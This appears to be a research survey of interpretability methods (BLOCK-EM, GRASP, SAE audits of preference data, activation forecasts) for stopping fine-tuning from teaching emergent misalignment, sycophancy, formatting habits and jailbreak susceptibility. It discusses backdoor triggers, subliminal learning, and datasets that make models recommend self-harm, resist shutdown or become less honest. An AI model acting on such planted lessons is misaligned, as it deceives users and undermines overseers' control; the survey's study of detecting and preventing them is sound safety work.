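- **Drift:** fine-tuning changes what the SAE's features represent, so the penalty no longer acts on the right concepts.
- **Later layers:** layers 21 to 32 learn to produce misaligned answers from layer-20 activations that contain no misaligned signal.
- **Other directions:** layers up to 20 learn to carry the misaligned signal along directions that the 20 features do not cover.

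BLOCK-EM reports, as evidence against drift, that the SAE continued to reconstruct the layer-20 activations well. This is a weak test, because an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even if some of its features now play a different role in the model. The paper also cites earlier findings that features usually keep their function between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

The evidence against the later layers is stronger. Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier ones, so its return does not require changes to the later layers.

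They then used *activation patching*, which replaces one model's activations with another's on the same text. As the misaligned model wrote its answers, they replaced its layer-20 activation at each new token with the original model's. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights could not produce misaligned answers without a signal from earlier layers.

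In a second experiment, they patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, and let the model write its answer normally. Patching layers before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or later. This is weaker evidence, because the model could still develop the signal while writing, but it also suggests the signal arises early.

The patching experiments locate the signal at or before layer 20 but don't identify its directions, because each patch replaces the entire activation. To find them, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their three-stage search on the model whose misalignment had returned. They found that the model had kept some capacity for misalignment at layer 20, where the penalty acted. Twenty features there could still induce and repair misalignment, with an average score of 14, compared with 24 for the original set.

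### Blocking the new features as well

Penalising the new features too, in a combined set of 100 from both searches, kept misalignment lower than penalising the original 20. This held throughout training at every penalty strength tested.

It is less certain that the second search caused the improvement, because the combined set is also five times as large. In the single-pass experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and which search the features came from made little difference. A fairer test would compare the combined set with 100 features from the first search alone. If the two worked equally well, a trainer could start with a large set and skip the repeated searches.

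Other penalties have failed similarly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a persona vector, the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Fel and colleagues' analysis of how training rebuilds an ablated concept suggests why.

Blocking a whole subspace gives more complete protection than penalising selected features, but may have much greater drawbacks. The same paper extracted a persona subspace from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by running it on identical answers under a "reckless" and a "cautious" system prompt, which requires no misaligned model. Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left 27.5%. Removing the subspace from the weight updates instead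 had no effect.

However, the projection also reduced the model's score on the narrow task from 0.902 to zero. The task was to give bad advice, and both scores depend on the same judgement of how aligned an answer is, so the experiment cannot show whether the projection removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to portray a bad adviser. BLOCK-EM kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour in its single-pass tests, though on different models and data.

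## GRASP: finding the unwanted factor without labels

BLOCK-EM can help only after somebody has noticed the problem. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP (GRadient projection of Associated Spurious Patterns), which does not require anyone to notice it first. GRASP assumes that the unwanted factor makes the largest single change to the weights during ordinary fine-tuning. It finds that change, then repeats the fine-tuning while blocking it.

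### How the data tie a task to a persona

When a curator chooses a task for a dataset, that choice also gives the examples other properties in common. For example, code with hidden security holes demonstrates a task T, writing insecure code, but it also suggests a persona S, an author who conceals flaws from users. T and S occur together in every example, but only because of how the dataset was made. In causal terms, the curator's intent is a confounder, meaning a common cause of T and S, and the model learns both during fine-tuning.

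To explain why the persona appears on unrelated questions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

P(y|x) = Σₚ P(y|x, p) P(p|x)

Training on examples that share a persona raises that persona's probability, P(p|x), on all kinds of prompts. Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful answers half the time. If fine-tuning raises its probability from 0.1% to 8%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 4%, even on questions about marriage.

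The main evidence for this account is Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which training on the same insecure code caused no broad misalignment when the users in the data openly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on this teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data, so changing the apparent intent removed the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the task.

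Later tests found misalignment in some models trained on the control data. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the standard questions came with a remark about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same remark, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the teaching version led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than the original insecure code (1.8–5.2%). A harmless explanation in the training prompts can therefore limit misalignment to similar prompts without removing it, and in some models it may not help at all.

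### The algorithm

GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, find the largest component of the update ΔW.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights, start again from the original model, and subtract that component from every gradient.

The second stage uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

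Each part measures how far the input extends along a direction vₖ and writes that amount, multiplied by σₖ, along an output direction uₖ. The parts run from the largest σ to the smallest. GRASP keeps u₁ and v₁, and in the third stage it replaces each gradient g with

g′ = g − (u₁ᵀg v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

As an example, take a matrix with three inputs and three outputs. The columns show what it reads, the rows show what it writes, and the numbers are the update from ordinary fine-tuning:

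| | Any request | Request for web code | Request for database code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious voice | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flaw in web code | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Flaw in database code | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The largest component, the 4, makes the model adopt a malicious voice on any request. Both u₁ and v₁ are (1, 0, 0), so GRASP sets the top-left entry of every gradient to zero. The second training run can still learn both kinds of flaw.

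It can also learn the other entries in the top row. A positive number in the middle of that row would make the model adopt the malicious voice on requests for web code. The model would then pass a test with general questions but be misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data, much like the models from the teaching control. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report no test for this. In a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, GRASP blocks one dimension out of 16 million, which leaves many such routes open.

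The blocking works well. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients before it applies them, so some of the subtracted component could still enter the weights. In one model, the ratio of this component to the update's total size averaged 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP. The subtraction adds little computation, but GRASP requires fine-tuning the model twice.

### Three assumptions and two theorems

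To show when the largest component is the unwanted one, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split the gradient from each training example i into a persona part and a task part, gᵢ = gᵢˢ + gᵢᵀ. The update ΔW is proportional to the sum of these gradients over all N examples. They then make three assumptions:

1. The persona changes the weights in the same way on every example: gᵢˢ = αᵢ u_S v_Sᵀ, where the strengths αᵢ are positive and average ᾱ_S.
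2. The task is complex: gᵢᵀ = μ_T + ξᵢ, where the average task gradient μ_T spreads about evenly over r_T components. The noise ξᵢ averages zero and has a typical size of at most τ.
3. The original model does not expect the persona to accompany the task, so learning the connection takes large gradients: ᾱ_S ≫ ‖μ_T‖ and ᾱ_S ≫ τ/√N. Here ‖μ_T‖ is the overall size of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

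The first theorem bounds how closely the top singular vectors match the persona's directions:

|u₁·u_S| |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ_S√r_T) − O(τ/(ᾱ_S√N))

The left side is 1 for a perfect match. If the persona's average gradient is ten times as large as the task's, and the task has 16 components, the middle term is 2 × 0.1/4 = 0.05. The match is then at least 0.95 minus the noise term. More training examples shrink the noise term but not the middle term.

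The second theorem describes what the subtraction in the third stage removes from later gradients. It removes all of the persona part, except for an error of the kind in the first theorem. It also removes at most a fraction of order 1/√r_T of the average task gradient, which is about a quarter for 16 components and a tenth for 100. The theorem applies only while the persona keeps changing the weights along u_S v_Sᵀ, but in Fel and colleagues' experiments, networks rebuilt a blocked concept along other directions.

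If a persona needs several components, the method extends to this case by blocking the top k of them, where k is the point at which the singular values drop sharply. If no such drop recurs across the matrices, the theorem does not apply.

### Removing the correlation or the concept

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to ablation because it deletes a concept that the model may legitimately need. For example, a model that reviews code for security holes has to represent what an attacker would want. They argue that the trainer should remove only the new connection between the concept and the task. GRASP preserves the original model's use of the concept and stops fine-tuning from adding to it.

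*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argued that a classifier trained to detect a concept tends to use correlated features as well, so removing what it detects can harm the main task. GRASP has a similar problem, because when persona and task occur together in every example, the largest component of the update may mix them.

The objection applies most clearly to ablation in the finished model. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) ablates a concept only during training, so it does harm only if the model needs that concept to learn the task.

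### Insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code. They sampled 100 answers to each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions and tested the coding task on 1,000 held-out prompts. Besides the published CAFT results, they compared GRASP with the same gradient projection along a labelled direction, the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned answers. All figures are percentages:

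| Training | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT-PCA | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT-SAE | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

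After three epochs, the model trained with GRASP gave no misaligned answers out of 800, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. It kept 98% of the task score and 97% of the improvement over the original model. After two epochs it kept 86% of that improvement, about the same as the two versions of CAFT, so GRASP's advantage on the task depends on the third epoch.

The labelled direction worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned in the second. Blocking a gradient component does not necessarily stop the network from learning the persona another way, so the choice of component matters. A direction taken from activations may be a poor choice because training can strengthen a concept through weight changes that do not align with that direction. This would also fit the previous section's experiment, in which removing a persona subspace from the weight updates had no effect.

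The component GRASP blocked may partly represent a habit of answering every question as if it were a coding task, and nobody has shown that it represents a malicious persona. The 59.1% figure includes answers written as code, and the judge removes most of the answers it counts when filtering out incoherent ones. GRASP brought this unfiltered figure to zero as well.

### Bad medical advice

The second experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not run the labelled versions of CAFT here. Instead, they ablated a direction derived from GRASP's singular vectors from the activations, either during training or only in the finished model. They chose the ten layers for this with a small reference set. Adherence measures, from 0 to 5, how closely answers to medical questions match the style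 of the training data:

| Training | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed (%) | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.28 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.85 |
| Ablation in the finished model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without reducing adherence. Ablation in the finished model reduced misalignment slightly further but damaged the model. The ablated model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for the GRASP model, and engaged with only a third of the medical questions. This supports the objection that ablation deletes useful content.

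The results for ablation during training do not support this. That model had the highest adherence, well above ordinary fine-tuning, so it evidently did not need the ablated direction to learn the task. GRASP does better than this baseline only on misalignment, with about four misaligned answers against ten. Each method has a single reported score, with no measure of variation between training runs.

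### Political drift from financial advice

Both of those datasets are synthetic. For a more natural case, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took posts from 43 Reddit finance forums and had GPT-4o classify their political lean. They trained the same small model on 2,385 right-leaning posts and 1,022 neutral ones. They had it continue 600 prompts on topics such as immigration and gun control. Each continuation scored 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 if it was neutral or mixed. GPT-4o also rated the financial substance of 150 answers to personal finance questions from 0 to 5.

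| Model | Average political score | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation in the finished model | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning moved the political score to the right by 0.137, and GRASP reduced this drift to 0.061. GRASP's lead over ablation during training is clearer than its lead over ablation in the finished model, which is only 0.019, about the size of the sampling error for 600 answers.

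The financial scores are less clearly a success. The original model gave more substantial advice than any of the fine-tuned ones, so the training damaged the ability it was supposed to improve. GRASP limited the damage, but a developer who wanted good advice without political drift would do best not to train on these posts.

GRASP may simply have made the model learn less from the posts, since both its scores lie between those of ordinary fine-tuning and the original model. Blocking a random component of the gradient, lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier would test this. None of the three experiments includes these controls, and none compares GRASP with inoculation prompting or adding harmless data.

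### When the unwanted factor is not the largest

GRASP blocks whichever component is largest, even if it is part of the task. The toy matrix shows what happens when its three numbers change:

| Case | Malicious voice | Web code | Database code | What GRASP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue, varied task | 4 | 3 | 2 | The malicious voice |
| Simple task | 4 | 5 | 0 | The whole task |
| Weak cue | 1 | 3 | 2 | The larger part of the task |

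With a simple task, GRASP gives the worst possible result, because the second run learns the persona and not the task. The trainer would at least notice the low task score. The failure with a weak cue is harder to notice, because the model learns part of the task and keeps the persona.

The largest singular value was on average 2.3 times the second largest in the medical experiments and 2.8 times in the political ones. The leading component is therefore clear, but the guarantee that it matches the persona is weak. If the largest value belongs to the persona and the second largest to the task, the proof of the first theorem guarantees a match of only about 1 − 2/2.3 = 0.13 for the medical model and 0.29 for the political one. The true match could be much closer, since in the toy matrix it is perfect whenever the persona's number is the largest.

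A dominant component is not a sign of a spurious cue either, because the intended task can also produce one. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) examined a Qwen model fine-tuned on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and found a leading output direction that was very similar across layers. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) linked top singular vectors to many lessons that developers presumably intended, including refusals, translation and step-by-step mathematics. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that image classifiers kept 99% of their accuracy after their updates were heavily compressed to the leading components. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise trainers to inspect the top vectors and judge whether they represent something worth removing, so deciding to block a component still requires human judgement even though finding it requires no labels.

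Weak cues occur in practice too. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a model deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. In their example matrix, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth singular vector, so GRASP would have blocked a different direction. Size can also be a poor guide to importance, as *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) found in small networks that had learned algorithms. Keeping only the components that made up about 88% of each update's squared size left most of these networks performing near chance.

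Evidence on emergent misalignment is mixed. If the persona produced the largest gradients, misalignment should appear early in training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the insecure-code task before becoming misaligned, whereas reckless medical advice made all 12 of their models misaligned well before they finished learning the task. Neither result is conclusive, because the weights could move towards a persona long before the answers change.

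*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measures the gradients more directly, by calculating how much the first training step raises the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code had a larger effect than the same code requested for teaching, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. A first step on harmless chat data had a larger effect than either. The part of the gradient that reflects malicious intent therefore looks small, at least at the start of training.

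The same paper includes the closest independent test of GRASP's approach. It combined the leading singular vectors from three misaligned models' updates into a set of eight directions, then prevented a new fine-tuning run from writing along them. Misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. GRASP might do better because it takes separate vectors for each matrix, from the same data it is correcting. Running it on that 14-billion-parameter model would be a harder test than the medical experiment, where ordinary fine-tuning made fewer than 3% of answers misaligned.

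## Finding and removing unwanted lessons in preference data

Bhalla and colleagues look for the unwanted factor in the training data before any fine-tuning, whereas GRASP requires a complete fine-tuning run first. They work with preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a chosen answer that a judge preferred, and a rejected answer. Developers use such data late in training to make a model more helpful, but the model can also learn anything else that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, such as heavy formatting or flattery.

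### How an unwanted concept enters the reward

Preference training looks for a policy π, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability. The policy should earn a high reward r without moving far from the original model π₀, so training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the cost of moving. Writing out the divergence turns this into

−β E[log π(y|x) − log(π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

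Up to a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and a policy proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). A divergence is zero when two policies are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), an *exponential tilt*, and rescales the results so they sum to one. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, the tilt is a product with one factor per concept.

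Suppose a model's answers are accurate or inaccurate, and flattering or plain, with all four combinations equally likely. The trainer wants accuracy, but the judges also liked flattery. With β = 1, let accuracy earn a reward of ln 4 and flattery ln 3. Training then makes accurate answers four times as likely relative to inaccurate ones, and flattering answers three times as likely relative to plain ones. Subtracting the flattery score from the reward removes the second factor:

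| Answer | Before training | Full reward | Flattery score subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, plain | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Accurate, plain | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Inaccurate, flattering | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Accurate, flattering | 25% | 60% | 40% |

After training with the full reward, 75% of answers flatter the user. Subtracting the score once lowers this to 50%, the same as before training, and 80% of answers are accurate in both cases. Subtracting it twice would lower flattery to 25%, so a trainer can also push a trait below its original level.

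The subtraction works this neatly only because the two concepts are independent. Suppose the original model's accurate answers were usually flattering, with 40% of all answers both accurate and flattering, 40% neither, 10% only accurate, and 10% only flattering. Rewarding accuracy alone would then raise flattery from 50% to 68%. Bhalla and colleagues state the independence assumption explicitly, and most of their failures occur where it does not hold.

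### Auditing the data with features

To find concepts that the data reward, Bhalla and colleagues trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had not yet had preference training. They applied it to Dolci, a public dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI uses for its Olmo models. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Group features that tend to be active together, which gave 814 clusters. A single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour.
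2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 groups by the feature clusters active in either answer, ignoring which answer the judge chose.
3. Within each group, measure how much more often a cluster's features appear in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same measure for the rest of the data.
4. Keep differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data, and have a language model describe them.

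Suppose that among pairs about weapons, a refusal feature appears only in the chosen answer 10% of the time and only in the rejected answer 40% of the time. The measure is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. If the measure is +0.05 for all other pairs, the difference is −0.35, which suggests that the data teach the model to refuse less often about weapons. Subtracting the measure for the other pairs matters because chosen answers may be longer in general, which would make most features look preferred.

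A second procedure groups features of the prompts and identifies which response features the judges favoured for each kind of prompt. It can find narrower lessons, such as to use flattery in answers about physics.

To check the audit, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The main procedure predicted the changes in feature activity well (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-based one less well (R² = 0.58). This is a fairly easy test, because the prompts came from Dolci and the same kind of features measured both the prediction and the outcome. It shows that the model learned what the data favour on familiar prompts, but not that the audit would have predicted changes on unfamiliar prompts, such as those seen in emergent misalignment.

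The descriptions were still useful. They pointed to chosen answers that comply with unsafe requests, flatter people who ask about physics, identify the benchmark a question comes from, contain crude fan fiction, or add links on sensitive subjects. In separate tests, each behaviour was more common after preference training.

### Four remedies

Once a trainer knows which concept to remove, Bhalla and colleagues offer four ways to keep the reward from teaching it:

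| Remedy | What the trainer changes | Does applying it require internal access? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Adds the concept's direction to the activations during training | Yes |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the concept from the reward | Only if the score comes from activations |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the concept in the training prompt | No |
| Data filtering | Removes examples or words that carry the concept | No |

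They implement reward shaping within *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the tilt formula to treat β log(π/π₀) as the reward. Let Δ be the amount by which log(π/π₀) is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The ordinary loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function. Reward shaping changes it to

−log σ(βΔ + λ(s₊ − s₋))

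where s₊ and s₋ are the concept's scores in the chosen and rejected answers. The scores can come from an SAE feature, a probe or a steering direction. At the start of training Δ is zero, and the strength of the push towards the chosen answer is σ(−λ(s₊ − s₋)). Without shaping this is 0.5 for every pair. If flattery accounts for the preference and the added term is 2, the push falls to 0.12. If the judge chose the less flattering answer and the term is −2, the push rises to 0.88. The model then learns mostly from preferences that flattery cannot explain.

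### Traits planted in 5% of the data

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the remedies on traits they had added themselves: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and working the word "goblin" into explanations. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the answers in the supervised fine-tuning data (87,000). They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680) with pairs in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one did not. They had to change both datasets because preference training mainly amplifies what a model already does.

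This was enough to teach every trait. In the goblin experiment, half of the answers to reasoning benchmarks mentioned goblins. All four remedies, applied only during preference training, reduced the traits substantially, though by varying amounts. Filtering, which here meant removing individual words, worked less reliably for diffuse traits such as formality than for goblins.

The experiment provides little evidence about finding unwanted concepts, because the trainers knew each trait and generated examples of it to build a detector. The detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.96 on held-out answers, but real preference data rarely contain such clean examples.

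### Resistance to jailbreaks

As the audit had warned, models gave harmful answers more often on benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks after training on Dolci. Bhalla and colleagues found the same problem in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on an older preference dataset, Tulu 3.

They scored each answer by its activations along a refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. In the table, the left number is the percentage of harmful answers (lower is better), and the right number is the percentage of harmless requests the model complied with (higher is better).

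| Training | Llama 8B | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.7 / 88.8 | 12.0 / 89.6 | 9.0 / 90.0 | 7.4 / 88.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 / 98.8 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 19.7 / 97.6 |
| Steering on chosen answers | 5.9 / 82.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 |
| Filtering | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 |
| Reward shaping | 4.0 / 84.4 | 1.4 / 80.4 | 3.4 / 96.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

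Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful answers in every model. Bhalla and colleagues favour it because its strength is adjustable and it can teach more refusal than the data contain, but it also made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than they had before preference training. Filtering reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests in all four models compared with the same starting point, though the reduction in harmful answers was negligible on the 8B model. A developer who cares about needless refusals could reasonably prefer filtering. No remedy changed accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks by much more than a percentage point.

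The table shows the best setting for each remedy, which favors remedies tried with more settings. On the 7B and 8B models, Bhalla and colleagues tried twelve settings for steering, four for reward shaping and three for filtering. On the 32B model they tried one setting for each, and reward shaping still came first, followed by filtering.

Steering did poorly at first because the model learned to compensate for it. Bhalla and colleagues first steered on chosen answers that refused, to make the model learn refusal more strongly, but after training the refusal direction had less effect on the model's behaviour. They then steered on the rejected answers, so that the steering would account for the data's bias against refusing. On the 70B model, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 17.9% to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and they left it out of the comparison.

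### Formatting

Models trained on Dolci also used more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time on the 8B model and measured whether its frequency returned to its level before preference training. Reward shaping and removing individual words worked best overall, with little loss of accuracy on other tasks.

The results depended heavily on the detector. For bold text, a detector based on the difference between mean activations had an F1 of 0.52 on individual tokens, while a small attention-based probe reached 0.93. Most remedies also reduced other formatting, because a probe for bold text can detect decorated text in general. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because one feature covers bold text only in certain contexts.

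Formatting is a good test case because a text search can count it exactly, but that also means a trainer could find it without a probe. Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to filter whole examples but not to remove individual words, so their results do not show whether the probes added anything over text patterns for word-level filtering.

### Sycophancy and other narrow behaviours

The behaviours that the prompt-based audit found were much harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tested each with 100 prompts on the 8B model:

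| Behaviour | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | With the best remedy | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's physics question (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | Reward shaping |
| Benchmarks correctly identified | 8% | 25% | 23% | Reward shaping |
| Crude fan fiction (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | Keyword filter |
| Invented links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 | Text search for web addresses |

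Reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in praise. The other remedies undid 7% to 15% of the increases they targeted. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it came from removing the 3.75% of preference pairs found by a plain text search. Reward shaping at four strengths left 399 to 429 invented links.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these behaviours are too entangled with others, and too rare in the data, for the remedies to isolate. The fan fiction supports this. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of it, so the model had already learned the behaviour. Other preference pairs could then amplify it even after the filter had removed the obvious ones. General sycophancy was also high before preference training. Stronger reward shaping brought it back down only to about that level, and very strong shaping reduced accuracy.

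Bhalla and colleagues also showed that reward shaping can strengthen a trait. Making the model more playful worked, but accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest. Making it more poetic on about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, or 2.4% of the data, kept accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary DPO at every strength. They take this as support for their view that the failures came from sparse data. This support is weak because amplification gets its training signal from the added score, whereas removal has to cancel a signal spread through the data.

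### Finding a problem and fixing it

These results are stronger evidence for using interpretability to find problems than for using it to fix them. The audit produced specific suspicions about a dataset that developers already used, and safety benchmarks confirmed the most serious one. Among the repairs, a text search worked best on invented links, and filtering gave a good balance on refusals. The refusal filter used activations to choose which pairs to remove, but recognising a refusal does not require them. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, to identify refusals.

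In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches, using SAE features to explain seven preference datasets and ordinary data changes to correct one of them. They found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while annotators of two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

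It is less clear whether SAE features are the best way to find such problems. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into a short list of written principles, which can also expose annotators' biases. Bhalla and colleagues do not compare their audit with this method or with having a language model read the pairs. A language model could feasibly read all of Dolci, since they used one to classify all 260,000 chosen answers to find the creative writing. However, they chose that category beforehand, while the feature audit can suggest categories nobody has thought of.

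### Predicting behaviour before training

Some side effects of training aren't visible in the data. A model can pick up a preference for pandas from number sequences written by another model with that preference, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict such effects from activations. They run the model on the dataset before training it and average its activations at the last token of each example. They then steer the model with this average at every layer, at strength α, while it answers test questions. The answers are used to predict how the model would behave after training. Unlike a persona vector, the average requires no named trait or contrasting examples.

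The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the fourth has the wrong direction. GPT-4o detected nothing in any of the four datasets, even when the prompt explained subliminal learning and, in the Reagan example, named the bias to look for.

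The forecasts also depend on α. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they describe as the one from the strongest setting that kept the model coherent. Their cut-off for treating a small shift as no shift also varies by model and task. An auditor with a new dataset would have to choose both α and the cut-off in advance.

The safety forecasts are weaker. Before training, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts. The forecasts were almost identical for training on secure code (45.05%) and insecure code (44.85%), and the actual rates were 47.85% and 45.40%. The test therefore did not reproduce emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned but training on secure code does not. For harmless instructions on safety topics, adding the vector (α = 2) gave a forecast of 47.25%, and subtracting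 it (α = −2) gave 48.00%. Because both changes raised the rate, the increase looks more like a general disturbance to the model than the effect of a lesson in the data.

The method took 449 seconds of GPU time on the panda data, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. Four examples were enough to predict the direction of the Reagan shift, but every example in that dataset was biased, and a real dataset would mix biased examples with ordinary ones.

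Reading the data can still reveal side effects, despite GPT-4o's failure. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to create 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers. The datasets look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere, for example by making it recommend self-harm or resist shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect in 63% of trials and a frontier language model did so in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

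That is strong evidence that a current model can beat human readers, but the task was easier than a real audit. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, which implies a choice between two possibilities, whereas a developer has to consider every way a model might change. Ye and colleagues cite a real case in which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, a problem discovered only after deployment.

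The two methods may also suit different data. A reader can reason about what business advice might teach but can infer little from a list of numbers, and activations might still carry a signal there. Ye and colleagues released their datasets partly to test such predictions, and comparing both methods on them would be much fairer than the comparison with GPT-4o.

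## Whether methods that look inside the model beat those that do not

Marks, who worked on both SHIFT and concept ablation fine-tuning, expects interpretability to do worse than ordinary training on most problems where the bad behaviour is easy to elicit and detect. Ordinary training needs inputs that resemble the situations of interest and some way to judge the model's responses, such as labels, demonstrations or a grader. A trainer who has both can collect examples of the bad behaviour and train against them. Marks is comparing interpretability with the best possible ordinary training method, even if nobody has tried it on the problem yet.

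Steering is one of his examples. A trainer who builds a sycophancy vector from contrasting demonstrations could have fine-tuned the model on those demonstrations instead. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for this view from AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods. It also criticizes many interpretability papers for not rigorously comparing their methods with such alternatives.

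Interpretability is more likely to beat other methods when the trainer lacks inputs that separate good behaviour from bad, or can't reliably judge the model's outputs. If a trainer has only examples of male professors and female nurses, a classifier that uses profession and one that uses gender will agree on all of them. A reviewer may have plenty of a model's code and still miss a cheat that the model itself represents as a cheat. In both cases the trainer could try to judge how the model reaches its output, but current tools may not be good enough.

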